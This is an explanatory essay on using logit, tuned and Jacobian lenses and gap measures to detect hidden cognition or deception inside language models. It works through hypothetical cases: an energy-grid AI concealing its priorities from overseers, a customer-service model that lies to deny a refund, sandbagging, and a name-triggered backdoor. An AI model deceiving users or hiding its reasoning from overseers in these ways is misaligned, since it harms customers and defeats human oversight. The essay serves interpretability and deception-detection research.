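# Gaps between a language model's intermediate predictions and its final answer as evidence of hidden cognition

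## How a language model builds an answer, and what a gap might show

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. For each prediction, the text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the user sees only the last layer's prediction. Researchers can stop at a middle layer and decode the answer the network would give if the computation ended there. This intermediate prediction may match the final answer, it may be noise, or it may sometimes be correct when the final answer is wrong.

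Such a gap interests people who worry about hidden cognition. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a post on an AI safety forum, uses the term for processing that leads to bad outcomes and escapes oversight. Its example is a system that runs a city's energy grid, comes to put its own operational efficiency ahead of the city's needs, and conceals this because its overseers would object. The post expresses the hope that traces of the concealed processing remain inside the network. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) likewise argues that monitoring a model from outside has structural limits and that reading its internal representations is more promising. An intermediate prediction that contradicts the final answer would be about the simplest such trace, but whether it is one depends on what happens between the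 layers.

### One prompt, layer by layer

A competent language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to teach the mechanism to people with no technical background. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

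A layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write them as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. It has no access to later positions. The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each position separately: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Roughly speaking,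 attention heads route information, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

Because access is one-way, the layers at the tokens of "Colosseum" cannot use the words "is in the city of", which come later. They gather attributes that would serve many possible continuations, such as Rome, Italy or gladiators. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes this enrichment of the subject and the next step, in which attention at the last token extracts from the subject the attribute that the prompt requires. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) distinguishes attention heads that respond to the subject, heads that respond to the relation (here, being in a city) and heads that respond to both. The subject heads respond whatever the relation is, so they also extract attributes that the prompt does not require.

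After the last layer, $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$s = W_U h_L, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For example, if the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris", with scores of 18, 15 and 13, their probabilities would be roughly 95, 5 and 0.6 per cent.

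Because every component only adds to the residual stream, a logit is itself a sum, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. Write $w$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to "Rome", and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what attention and the MLP add at layer $k$. Leaving aside a normalisation step, which for any fixed input acts roughly as a rescaling, the score for "Rome" is

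$$s_{\text{Rome}} = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( w \cdot a_k + w \cdot m_k \right)$$

Each head and each MLP can thus raise or lower a word's score. Suppression occurs when a late component lowers the score of "Rome" after earlier ones have raised it. A late flip, where the top-ranked answer changes in the later layers, can happen without suppression. Suppose that partway through the layers "Rome" has a score of 18 and "Paris" has 15. If the remaining layers add 4 to "Paris" and don't change "Rome", "Paris" wins by 19 to 18 without any suppression of "Rome". If they instead subtracted 4 from "Rome", the odds between the two words would be the same, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. A plot of probabilities across layers therefore cannot show, by itself, which of these happened.

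Researchers read the middle layers with a lens, which decodes a middle-layer vector into vocabulary tokens, or with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (its internal vectors) to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. Neither tool alters the computation. In activation patching, researchers change the computation by copying an activation from one run into another, then check whether the output changes. Suppose they copy a vector from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". That vector was enough to produce the difference. In ablation, they remove or zero a component to see what depends on it.

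### What a gap might indicate

Suppose the middle layers rank "Rome" first at the final position, but the model outputs "Paris". At least four things could explain this.

The information may be present but unused. A subject head may have extracted "Rome" as a by-product that no later component uses. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold such leftovers from earlier processing. The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that people can learn about the world from information stored in a network's internal states even if those states are not states of knowledge.

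Alternatively, the model may have formed the answer "Rome", which later components then overrode. In that case, disabling those components would make the model answer "Rome". An override is not in itself evidence of purpose, since it could be caused by a false hint in the prompt or an instruction to answer as a character who is bad at geography.

The claim that a model intends to mislead is much narrower. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, would usually count. Being wrong does not count, and neither does saying something false without aiming to deceive anyone.

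A gap may also mean only that the computation was unfinished at the earlier layer. Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction, so the vector at layer 20 need not contain an answer. Decoding it shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

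### Honesty, truth and belief

A wrong answer does not reveal which of these occurred, and the reason is a distinction that *Truthful AI* (2021) states formally. For every statement $S$:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

A system is truthful when its output matches the facts, and honest when its output matches its own beliefs. An honest system with true beliefs must be truthful, so a false output means that the system either held a false belief or was dishonest, but doesn't show which. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls these alternatives capability failure and dishonesty. A dishonest system may also state a truth if it contradicts a belief that is false.

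To tell the failures apart, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, compares the model's answers to two prompts. A neutral prompt elicits the belief, a second prompt pressures the model to say something else, and a mismatch counts as dishonest. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does, because a prompt that tells Google's Gemini it is Qwen, a rival model, may change the model's belief about its identity rather than induce a lie. An intermediate prediction avoids this problem and so has an advantage over a behavioural test, because researchers read it in the same run that produces the statement. But the conclusion then depends on whether they interpret the prediction correctly.

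"Belief" here need not imply consciousness. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this into a test. They put many differently worded requests to a model about the same uncertain fact, asking it to state a probability, say, or to accept a bet or take a decision. They then suppose that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assume

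$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ fix the threshold for acting and how sharp it is. If a $z$ inferred from some of the responses predicts the others, belief is a useful description of the model. If the responses do not hang together, no value of $z$ will predict them.

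That approach works from outside the model, whereas the argument from the gap equates a belief with something decoded from a layer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for when an internal representation counts as a belief, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions the model is expected to get right, and coherent, so that it does not mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should also be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as one uses a belief, to settle its output. A single decoded token falls far short of these criteria. "Rome" at layer 20 is a candidate for the next word, and a candidate can rank high because it rhymes or because a character in a story would say it.

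### Two cases with the same trajectory

Suppose a customer-service model has access to a record showing that the company owes a customer a refund. The model read such records correctly in earlier tests, but its instructions favour low payouts. When the customer asks whether a refund is due, the middle layers rank "Yes" first, and the last few layers replace it with "No". This strongly suggests that the model knew a refund was due and lied, but does not prove it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies very similar conversations and first verifies that the model can recover the customer's entitlement. Even so, it warns that an entitlement signal decoded from the middle layers need not be a belief or a cause of the deceptive reply.

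*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) reports that when Llama-2, another Meta model, translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers yield the English "flower" and its final layers yield the Chinese "花". One word leads until another replaces it late, as in the refund case, but nobody would say that the model is concealing its English. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a person translating through their native language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* suggests instead that the middle layers work in an abstract space of concepts, partly separate from the words of any language. If so, "flower" may be only the decoder's closest match for a concept, and the model may never have had an English answer to conceal.

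### Five premises

What separates the two cases lies outside the trajectory, in the task, the incentive and the causal role of the word that lost. An inference from a gap to hidden cognition has to bring these in, and it takes five premises to do so:

1. The readout is faithful.
2. The model uses what is read.
3. The late change is suppression and not refinement.
4. Such suppression marks deception.
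5. This holds in new models and settings.

The conclusion depends on every premise, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, given those before it, should be about 33 per cent sure of them all. If a later premise fails, the earlier ones can still support a weaker conclusion. Premise 1 alone can establish hidden knowledge, meaning information that can be decoded from a model's activations but that its outputs do not express. Premises 1 to 3 establish that an answer was overridden, and only premise 4 introduces deception.

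Premise 1 concerns the decoder. The unembedding fits the last layer's vectors. A middle layer may organise its vectors differently, in which case the decoded word can be misleading or meaningless. A decoder with trained parts may also supply the answer itself, so Barez and colleagues ask for control tasks, which check how well a probe does on labels that the model wouldn't be expected to represent. The premise gains support when differently built readouts agree, and gains more support when changing the vector along the decoded direction changes the output as the reading predicts.

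Evidence for premise 2 has to come from patching and ablation. Finding no effect is only weak evidence against the premise, because models often carry the same information along several routes. The effect to expect also depends on how the model lies. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model trying to deceive does better with true beliefs, just as a truthful one does. A model that inverts every true answer has to compute the truth first, so patching in the opposite fact should change its "No" to "Yes". But a model that refuses every refund answers "No" whatever is in the record, so the same patch would not change its answer, even if its middle layers had represented the record correctly.

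Ablation seems useful for testing premise 3 as well, by disabling the late components and checking whether the earlier answer returns. But a returning answer doesn't by itself show suppression, since the same procedure might well bring back "flower" in the translation case. The answer counts as suppressed only if it was already a complete and correct response to the prompt, and the case is stronger if the same components leave such answers unchanged when nothing is at stake. If the late layers add something the prompt requires that the earlier prediction lacked, such as the right language or the last step of a calculation, the change is refinement.

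Even a clear case of suppression leaves premise 4 open. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads by its shape and an opossum plays dead by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice might show a large and regular late change, but its behavior would probably be closer to the opossum's reflex than to a bluff. Varying the circumstances can help distinguish the two. A false answer that persists when the listener plainly knows the truth suggests a conditioned response, while one that depends on the chance of being believed is better explained by strategy. The model could also be role-playing or simply obeying an instruction. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that even a proven mechanism of deception does not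 show that the goal behind it is the model's own, if training, the prompt or the surrounding software supplied that goal.

Premise 5 needs a detector that researchers fix in advance and then try on other models and in other situations, using cases they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such cases, and they see no guarantee that different deceptions share an internal mechanism. The premise could fail if a model writes out a plan to deceive before it answers. A model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the false answer may be the top prediction from the early layers onward, with no late change to detect.

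## Reading a prediction from a middle layer and measuring the gap

Reading a prediction from a middle layer requires a decoder, or lens. Several lenses exist, and they can give different predictions for the same vector. If a gap appears under one lens but not another, it may be an artifact of the lens, so the choice of lens matters for premise 1, that the readout is faithful.

### The logit lens

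The simplest decoder treats a middle-layer vector as if it came from the last layer. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced this logit lens in 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no training and works on any model whose weights are available.

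Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the formula ignores. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the last vector is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. It also assumes that all layers share one coordinate system, so that the direction for "Rome" at layer 20 is still the direction for "Rome" at the end. Both assumptions are reasonable near the output, where little remains to add. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the readings approach the final answer fairly steadily. On other models the lens does much worse. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers is often just the input token, the word that the model has only now read.

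A lens that returns plausible words with a systematic bias is more troublesome than one that returns nonsense, because nonsense is easier to spot. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the final layer's probabilities. An unbiased lens would give every token the same average probability as the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

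"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" concludes that one can't interpret a series of logit-lens readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational agent can't predict which way its own beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. Readings with a known bias, however, do move predictably. If the lens overrates "Yes" in a model's middle layers, for example, the probability of "Yes" will tend to fall in later layers on any yes-or-no question whose final answer is "No", whatever the topic.

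Even a sensible word read from an intermediate layer may not be a candidate answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The earlier readings are bland continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. The model presumably identified the animal as a step towards the number of legs, so the shift from "spider" to "eight" is not a change of answer.

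### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues replace the missing later layers with a learned correction, one for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer, and the constant vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average. Together they form an affine map. With the model held fixed, training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training the maps for all layers takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

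The tuned lens is far less biased than the logit lens and predicts text better at every depth. There is also decent causal evidence that it relies on features the model relies on too. Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens's prediction, then erased each one inside the model and measured how much the output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence on the lens and the influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that mattered much to the lens but little to the model. A probe trained on correct answers may also pick up facts that the model never worked out, but training a lens to match the model's own output doesn't reward this.

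However, the training target can hide gaps, because it penalises every difference between the lens's reading and the model's final answer. In the translation case, the middle layers yield the English "flower" and the output is Chinese. A lens trained on many such translations can learn to map the vector for "flower" to the Chinese word, which removes the gap without any change in the model. Similarly, a lens trained on conversations in which a model reliably turns "Yes" into "No" could learn to map the intermediate "Yes" to "No".

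In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) found that on prompts that models finally answer correctly, the logit lens showed the wrong answer leading in the middle layers. The effect shrank with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompt and returned with one trained on general text. Deng infers that the first tuned lens had learned the late change from the wrong answer to the right one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) say the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead". On one prompt, other lenses showed "Mars" and then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network. They also found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same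 for every input, so at those depths the tuned lens mostly repeats what the model tends to output in general.

A middle layer's prediction can also be more accurate than the final output on a task where the model has nothing to conceal. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), models predicted symbols from a random process whose correct next-symbol probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. The later layers may lose some accuracy, or the lens may smooth out some of the output's noise because it learns from many sequences at once.

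### Moving the vector into another prompt

Instead of approximating the later layers, researchers can let real layers do the decoding. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use activation patching for this, copying the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ into a second run, on a different prompt:

$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_{i})$$

The user chooses the second prompt, the position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ to overwrite, the map $f$ applied to the vector, and the model that receives it. After the overwrite, the second run finishes as usual. The logit lens is the special case in which $\ell^*$ is the last layer and $f$ is the identity. The tuned lens also uses the last layer, but its $f$ is affine.

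The prompt determines what the test elicits. Ghandeharioun and colleagues recover the next token with a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens ("tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2"), which encourages the model to name whatever arrives at the last position. From layer 10 upward, this method estimated the final prediction better than the logit lens or an affine lens in all four models they tried. With a prompt that asks for a description instead, they followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The early vectors produced descriptions of Great Britain, later ones produced descriptions of the Great Depression, and Alexander appeared only after that. These first descriptions were wrong because the model had not yet combined the words of the name, not because it had suppressed a belief about Great Britain.

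Transplanting the vector into a second run prevents the rest of its original prompt from contributing to the result. But the remaining layers of the second run can still add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. A vector that contains only "spider" may produce "eight" because those layers look up the number of legs. The method therefore shows what a state can cause in a neutral setting. This is more than a lens shows, but it doesn't establish what the state caused in the original run. Deng uses such transplants as the standard for comparing model families, after finding that the logit lens greatly exaggerated the middle-layer effect in Llama-3.

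### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues start from a different question: if the vector at layer $\ell$ changed slightly, how would the model's outputs change? The answer is a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in one coordinate of the middle vector. They average these matrices over positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in training:

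$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the method reduces to the logit lens. The slopes on a single prompt reflect both a general tendency to put a concept into words and the particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. Ten prompts already gave a better lens than the two older methods, and using more improved it modestly.

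Each token $w$ has its own direction at each layer, $v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of the unembedding, adjusted for the final normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small push in this direction raises the token's score faster, on average across contexts, than a push of the same size in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to read a concept and to add or remove it.

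On the spider prompt, *J-Space* finds "spiders" from layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, several layers before the logit lens finds anything similar. *U-Space* (2026), which builds on the method to study uncertainty, notes that the Jacobian lens works best at intermediate depths, from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on prompts whose intermediate concept they knew in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably. On multi-step questions, erasing its directions disturbed the output about twice as much as erasing those of the other lenses.

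Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since they want to find the concepts on the way to the output. A mismatch between a Jacobian-lens reading and the output is therefore normal, because the top word may be one that the model could use ten words later or never. Restricting the average to $t' = t$ makes the method more like the logit lens and better suited to comparing two candidate answers at one position.

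### Averaged slopes and regression

The Jacobian lens need not match a linear regression from middle vectors to final ones, even though both produce slopes. As a toy example, suppose one coordinate $h$ of the middle vector is 3 when the text is about a spider, which happens in one context out of ten, and 0 otherwise. A later layer adds 1 to the score for "eight" whenever $h$ exceeds 1.5.

The best-fitting line runs from 0 at $h=0$ to 1 at $h=3$, a slope of one third. A lens built on regression would therefore find some "eight" in a vector that so far contains only "spider". The function is flat at 0 and 3, the only values that occur, because a small change at either one doesn't cross the threshold. Its average slope is therefore zero, and the Jacobian lens finds no "eight". Regression includes what later layers usually compute, while the averaged Jacobian leaves out any step that a small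 change would not trigger.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the two agree. Let $f$ be the function from a middle vector to the average of the present and future final vectors. The regression slope is $W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly, by a result known as Stein's lemma. Otherwise the average Jacobian, $\bar J$, misses the regression slope by a covariance:

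$$\bar J = W^* - \text{Cov}\big(f(h),\,r(h)\big)$$

where $r(h)$ measures how the local slope of the log-density departs from that of a Gaussian. In the toy case $h$ sits in two separate clumps, so the departure is large. A further error remains even for the best possible line, because no line reproduces a bend. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the output, and they offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

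Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This does not directly contradict Yan and colleagues, who already allow for a bias, but describing the lens as approximate regression is of little use where the bias is large. Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged, and they show this mismatch in four open models.

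Their own account starts from a small push in direction $v$. Write $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the position $\tau$ tokens later. They define

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}$$

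The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high when the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, as the topic of a document does and a part of speech does not. Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high when the effect is the same in different contexts. Multiplied together, the numerators and denominators cancel:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

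The lens therefore gives the most weight to directions whose effects are large and similar across contexts. If a push moves the final vector by $(1,0)$ in half of all contexts and by $(-1,0)$ in the other half, then $a = 1$ but $\rho_c = 0$, and the direction vanishes from the average although it has a full effect each time. Ostrow and colleagues mention the instruction "today is opposite day" as something that changes how a model must process its other features. This matters when searching for hidden cognition because averaging can weaken a representation that works one way when the model is honest and the opposite way when it is not. How much it weakens depends on how often each situation occurs in the text used to fit the lens.

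Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. They tested their theory on small transformers trained to track three hidden variables. The lens ranked the variables in nearly the predicted order when the researchers varied magnitude or lag coherence, but the ranking was noisier when they varied context coherence. Nobody has yet shown that the theory predicts the lens's behaviour equally well in a large language model.

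Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the averaged effect. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours, so they concern the next few words. Others involve a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by many others, and these tend to carry concepts. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two contributions but found that they strengthened and weakened together. A single list of top tokens can therefore mix words the model is about to produce with concepts it may never state.

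### Measures of the gap

Once a lens has produced scores, researchers still have to decide what to compare. With one right answer $R$ and one wrong answer $W$, the obvious quantity is the logit margin at each layer, which also fixes the two-way probability of the right answer:

$$m_\ell = s_R^{\ell} - s_W^{\ell}, \qquad p_R^{\ell} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_\ell}}$$

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) computes the margin as a difference of log-probabilities, which equals the difference of logits because the softmax denominators cancel. It compares the first token of each answer, so the two answers must begin with different tokens. The choice of tokens can change the size of the measured effect. In one of Deng's experiments, the middle-layer effect was about five times as large when Deng scored the full wording of the options as when Deng scored their labels, "A" and "B".

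The probability gap, $p_R - p_W$, is easier to picture but depends on which tokens the probability is divided among. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tracks four options in a model that takes images and text. When the model wrongly chose a long option over a short correct one, the late layers raised each of the three long options from 0.25 to about 0.31, while the correct one fell to 0.10, a gap of −0.21. The paper describes the late layers as suppressing the correct answer, but the fall alone doesn't establish this, because the four probabilities must sum to one and raising the other three would also lower it.

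Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, a study of sycophancy, use a normalised decision score for each option $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{s_x - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the options and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if all the logits double, which helps when different layers work at different scales. It also depends on options that nobody is interested in. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the runner-up has a decision score of 0.5. If the last option drops to −5, the runner-up rises to 0.8, although its distance from the leader is the same.

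Other measures compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, under $P$, of the log-ratio between them:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree, has no upper limit and changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their mean, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, as *AdaCAD* (2024) sets out:

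$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Over the full vocabulary, both it and KL divergence can be large for reasons unrelated to the two candidate answers, such as one distribution favoring "yes" and the other "Yes". Papers also differ in which distributions they compare. The tuned lens is trained by comparing a middle layer's prediction with the final output on the same prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues compare the same layer's predictions on two prompts, one with a user's opinion and one without.

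*DoLa* (2023), a method for making a model's answers more factual, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence but interprets the gap in the opposite way, as knowledge added by the later layers. For each token, it picks the early layer whose prediction diverges most from the final one, then favours words whose probability has grown between the two. The same divergence can therefore be interpreted as suppression or as improvement. A search for the largest divergence will also always return some layer, so a large maximum is weak evidence of hidden cognition unless it is compared with the maximum on prompts where the model has no reason to hide anything. *DoLa* limits the search to a range of layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users choose this range beforehand on separate validation data.

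Deng deals with lens bias by taking the difference between two margins. The method, difference-in-differences, needs two prompts that are nearly identical but have opposite correct answers, for example because one contains a negation:

$$\text{DiD}(\ell) = m_\ell^{(a)} - m_\ell^{(b)}$$

Both margins compare the scores of the same two words in the same order, so if a lens overrates "Yes" by the same amount on both prompts, the error cancels when one margin is subtracted from the other. Deng then records the largest difference whose sign is opposite to that of the final value, using only layers between 25 and 90 per cent of the network's depth.

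Finally, a commitment layer is meant to say when the answer settles. In one common definition, which *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) applies to models for tabular data, it is the earliest layer from which the top answer stays the same to the end:

$$c = \min\{\ell : \hat y^{(k)} = \hat y^{(L)} \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

Belrose and colleagues call a similar quantity the prediction depth. It can be calculated only after the run has finished, and the model's confidence can keep changing in later layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, instead rank the options at each layer and look for the layer at which the eventual answer's average rank improves most. This gives one layer for a whole set of questions. It was layer 25 for their Qwen model on four sets, and layer 18 for their Llama model on three of the four. The average can hide late changes.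 On one set, the Llama model's accuracy was 59 per cent just after layer 18 and 74 per cent at the output, so many answers must have changed after the layer identified as decisive.

### One trajectory under each measure

Return to the refund question, where "Yes" is right, and suppose a model with only four layers. A lens gives margins of +0.5, +2.0, −0.5 and −1.5 for "Yes" over "No". If these are the only two answers, the other measures follow:

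| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Probability gap | +0.24 | +0.76 | −0.24 | −0.64 |
| Decision score of "Yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL of the output from the layer (nats) | 0.41 | 1.29 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 |

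For layer 2, the KL divergence is

$$0.18\,\ln\frac{0.18}{0.88} + 0.82\,\ln\frac{0.82}{0.12} \approx 1.29$$

If the distributions were in the opposite order, it would be 1.16. Layer 2 is furthest from the output on every measure except the decision score, which is the same for layers 1 and 2 because, with only two options, the leader always gets 1 and the other 0. The divergences have no sign, so the value would still be 1.29 if "No" had led at layer 2 and "Yes" had won by the same margin. The answer flips at layer 3, which is close to the output on either divergence. Layer 3 is also the commitment layer, although "No" has a probability of only 0.62 there.

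A second prompt can help show whether the lead for "Yes" at layer 2 reflected the customer's record. Suppose the same customer asks the same question, but the record now shows that no refund is due, and the margins of "Yes" over "No" at the four layers are +0.5, +2.0, −2.5 and −4.0. Subtracting these from the first prompt's margins gives differences-in-differences of 0, 0, +2.0 and +2.5. The lead at layer 2 had nothing to do with the record, since it was just as large when "Yes" was wrong. Information about the record appears only from layer 3 onward. It favours the right answer in both cases, but when that answer is "Yes", the effect is too small to overcome a general lean towards "No". If the second prompt had instead given −2.0 at layer 2, the difference there would have been +4.0, and layer 2 would have tracked the record.

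Even in that better case, the measurements don't identify the cause. A late component may have responded to the instruction to keep payouts low and overridden a finished answer. Or layer 2 may have taken in the record of the purchase, and layer 3 may then have wrongly applied a clause about deadlines. Both explanations can produce the same margins on both prompts, and therefore the same value for every measure in the table. Using raw scores instead of margins doesn't resolve this, because a component that lowers the score for "Yes" may lower every other word's score equally, which has no effect on the output. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change something inside the model during the run.

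### Decodable and used

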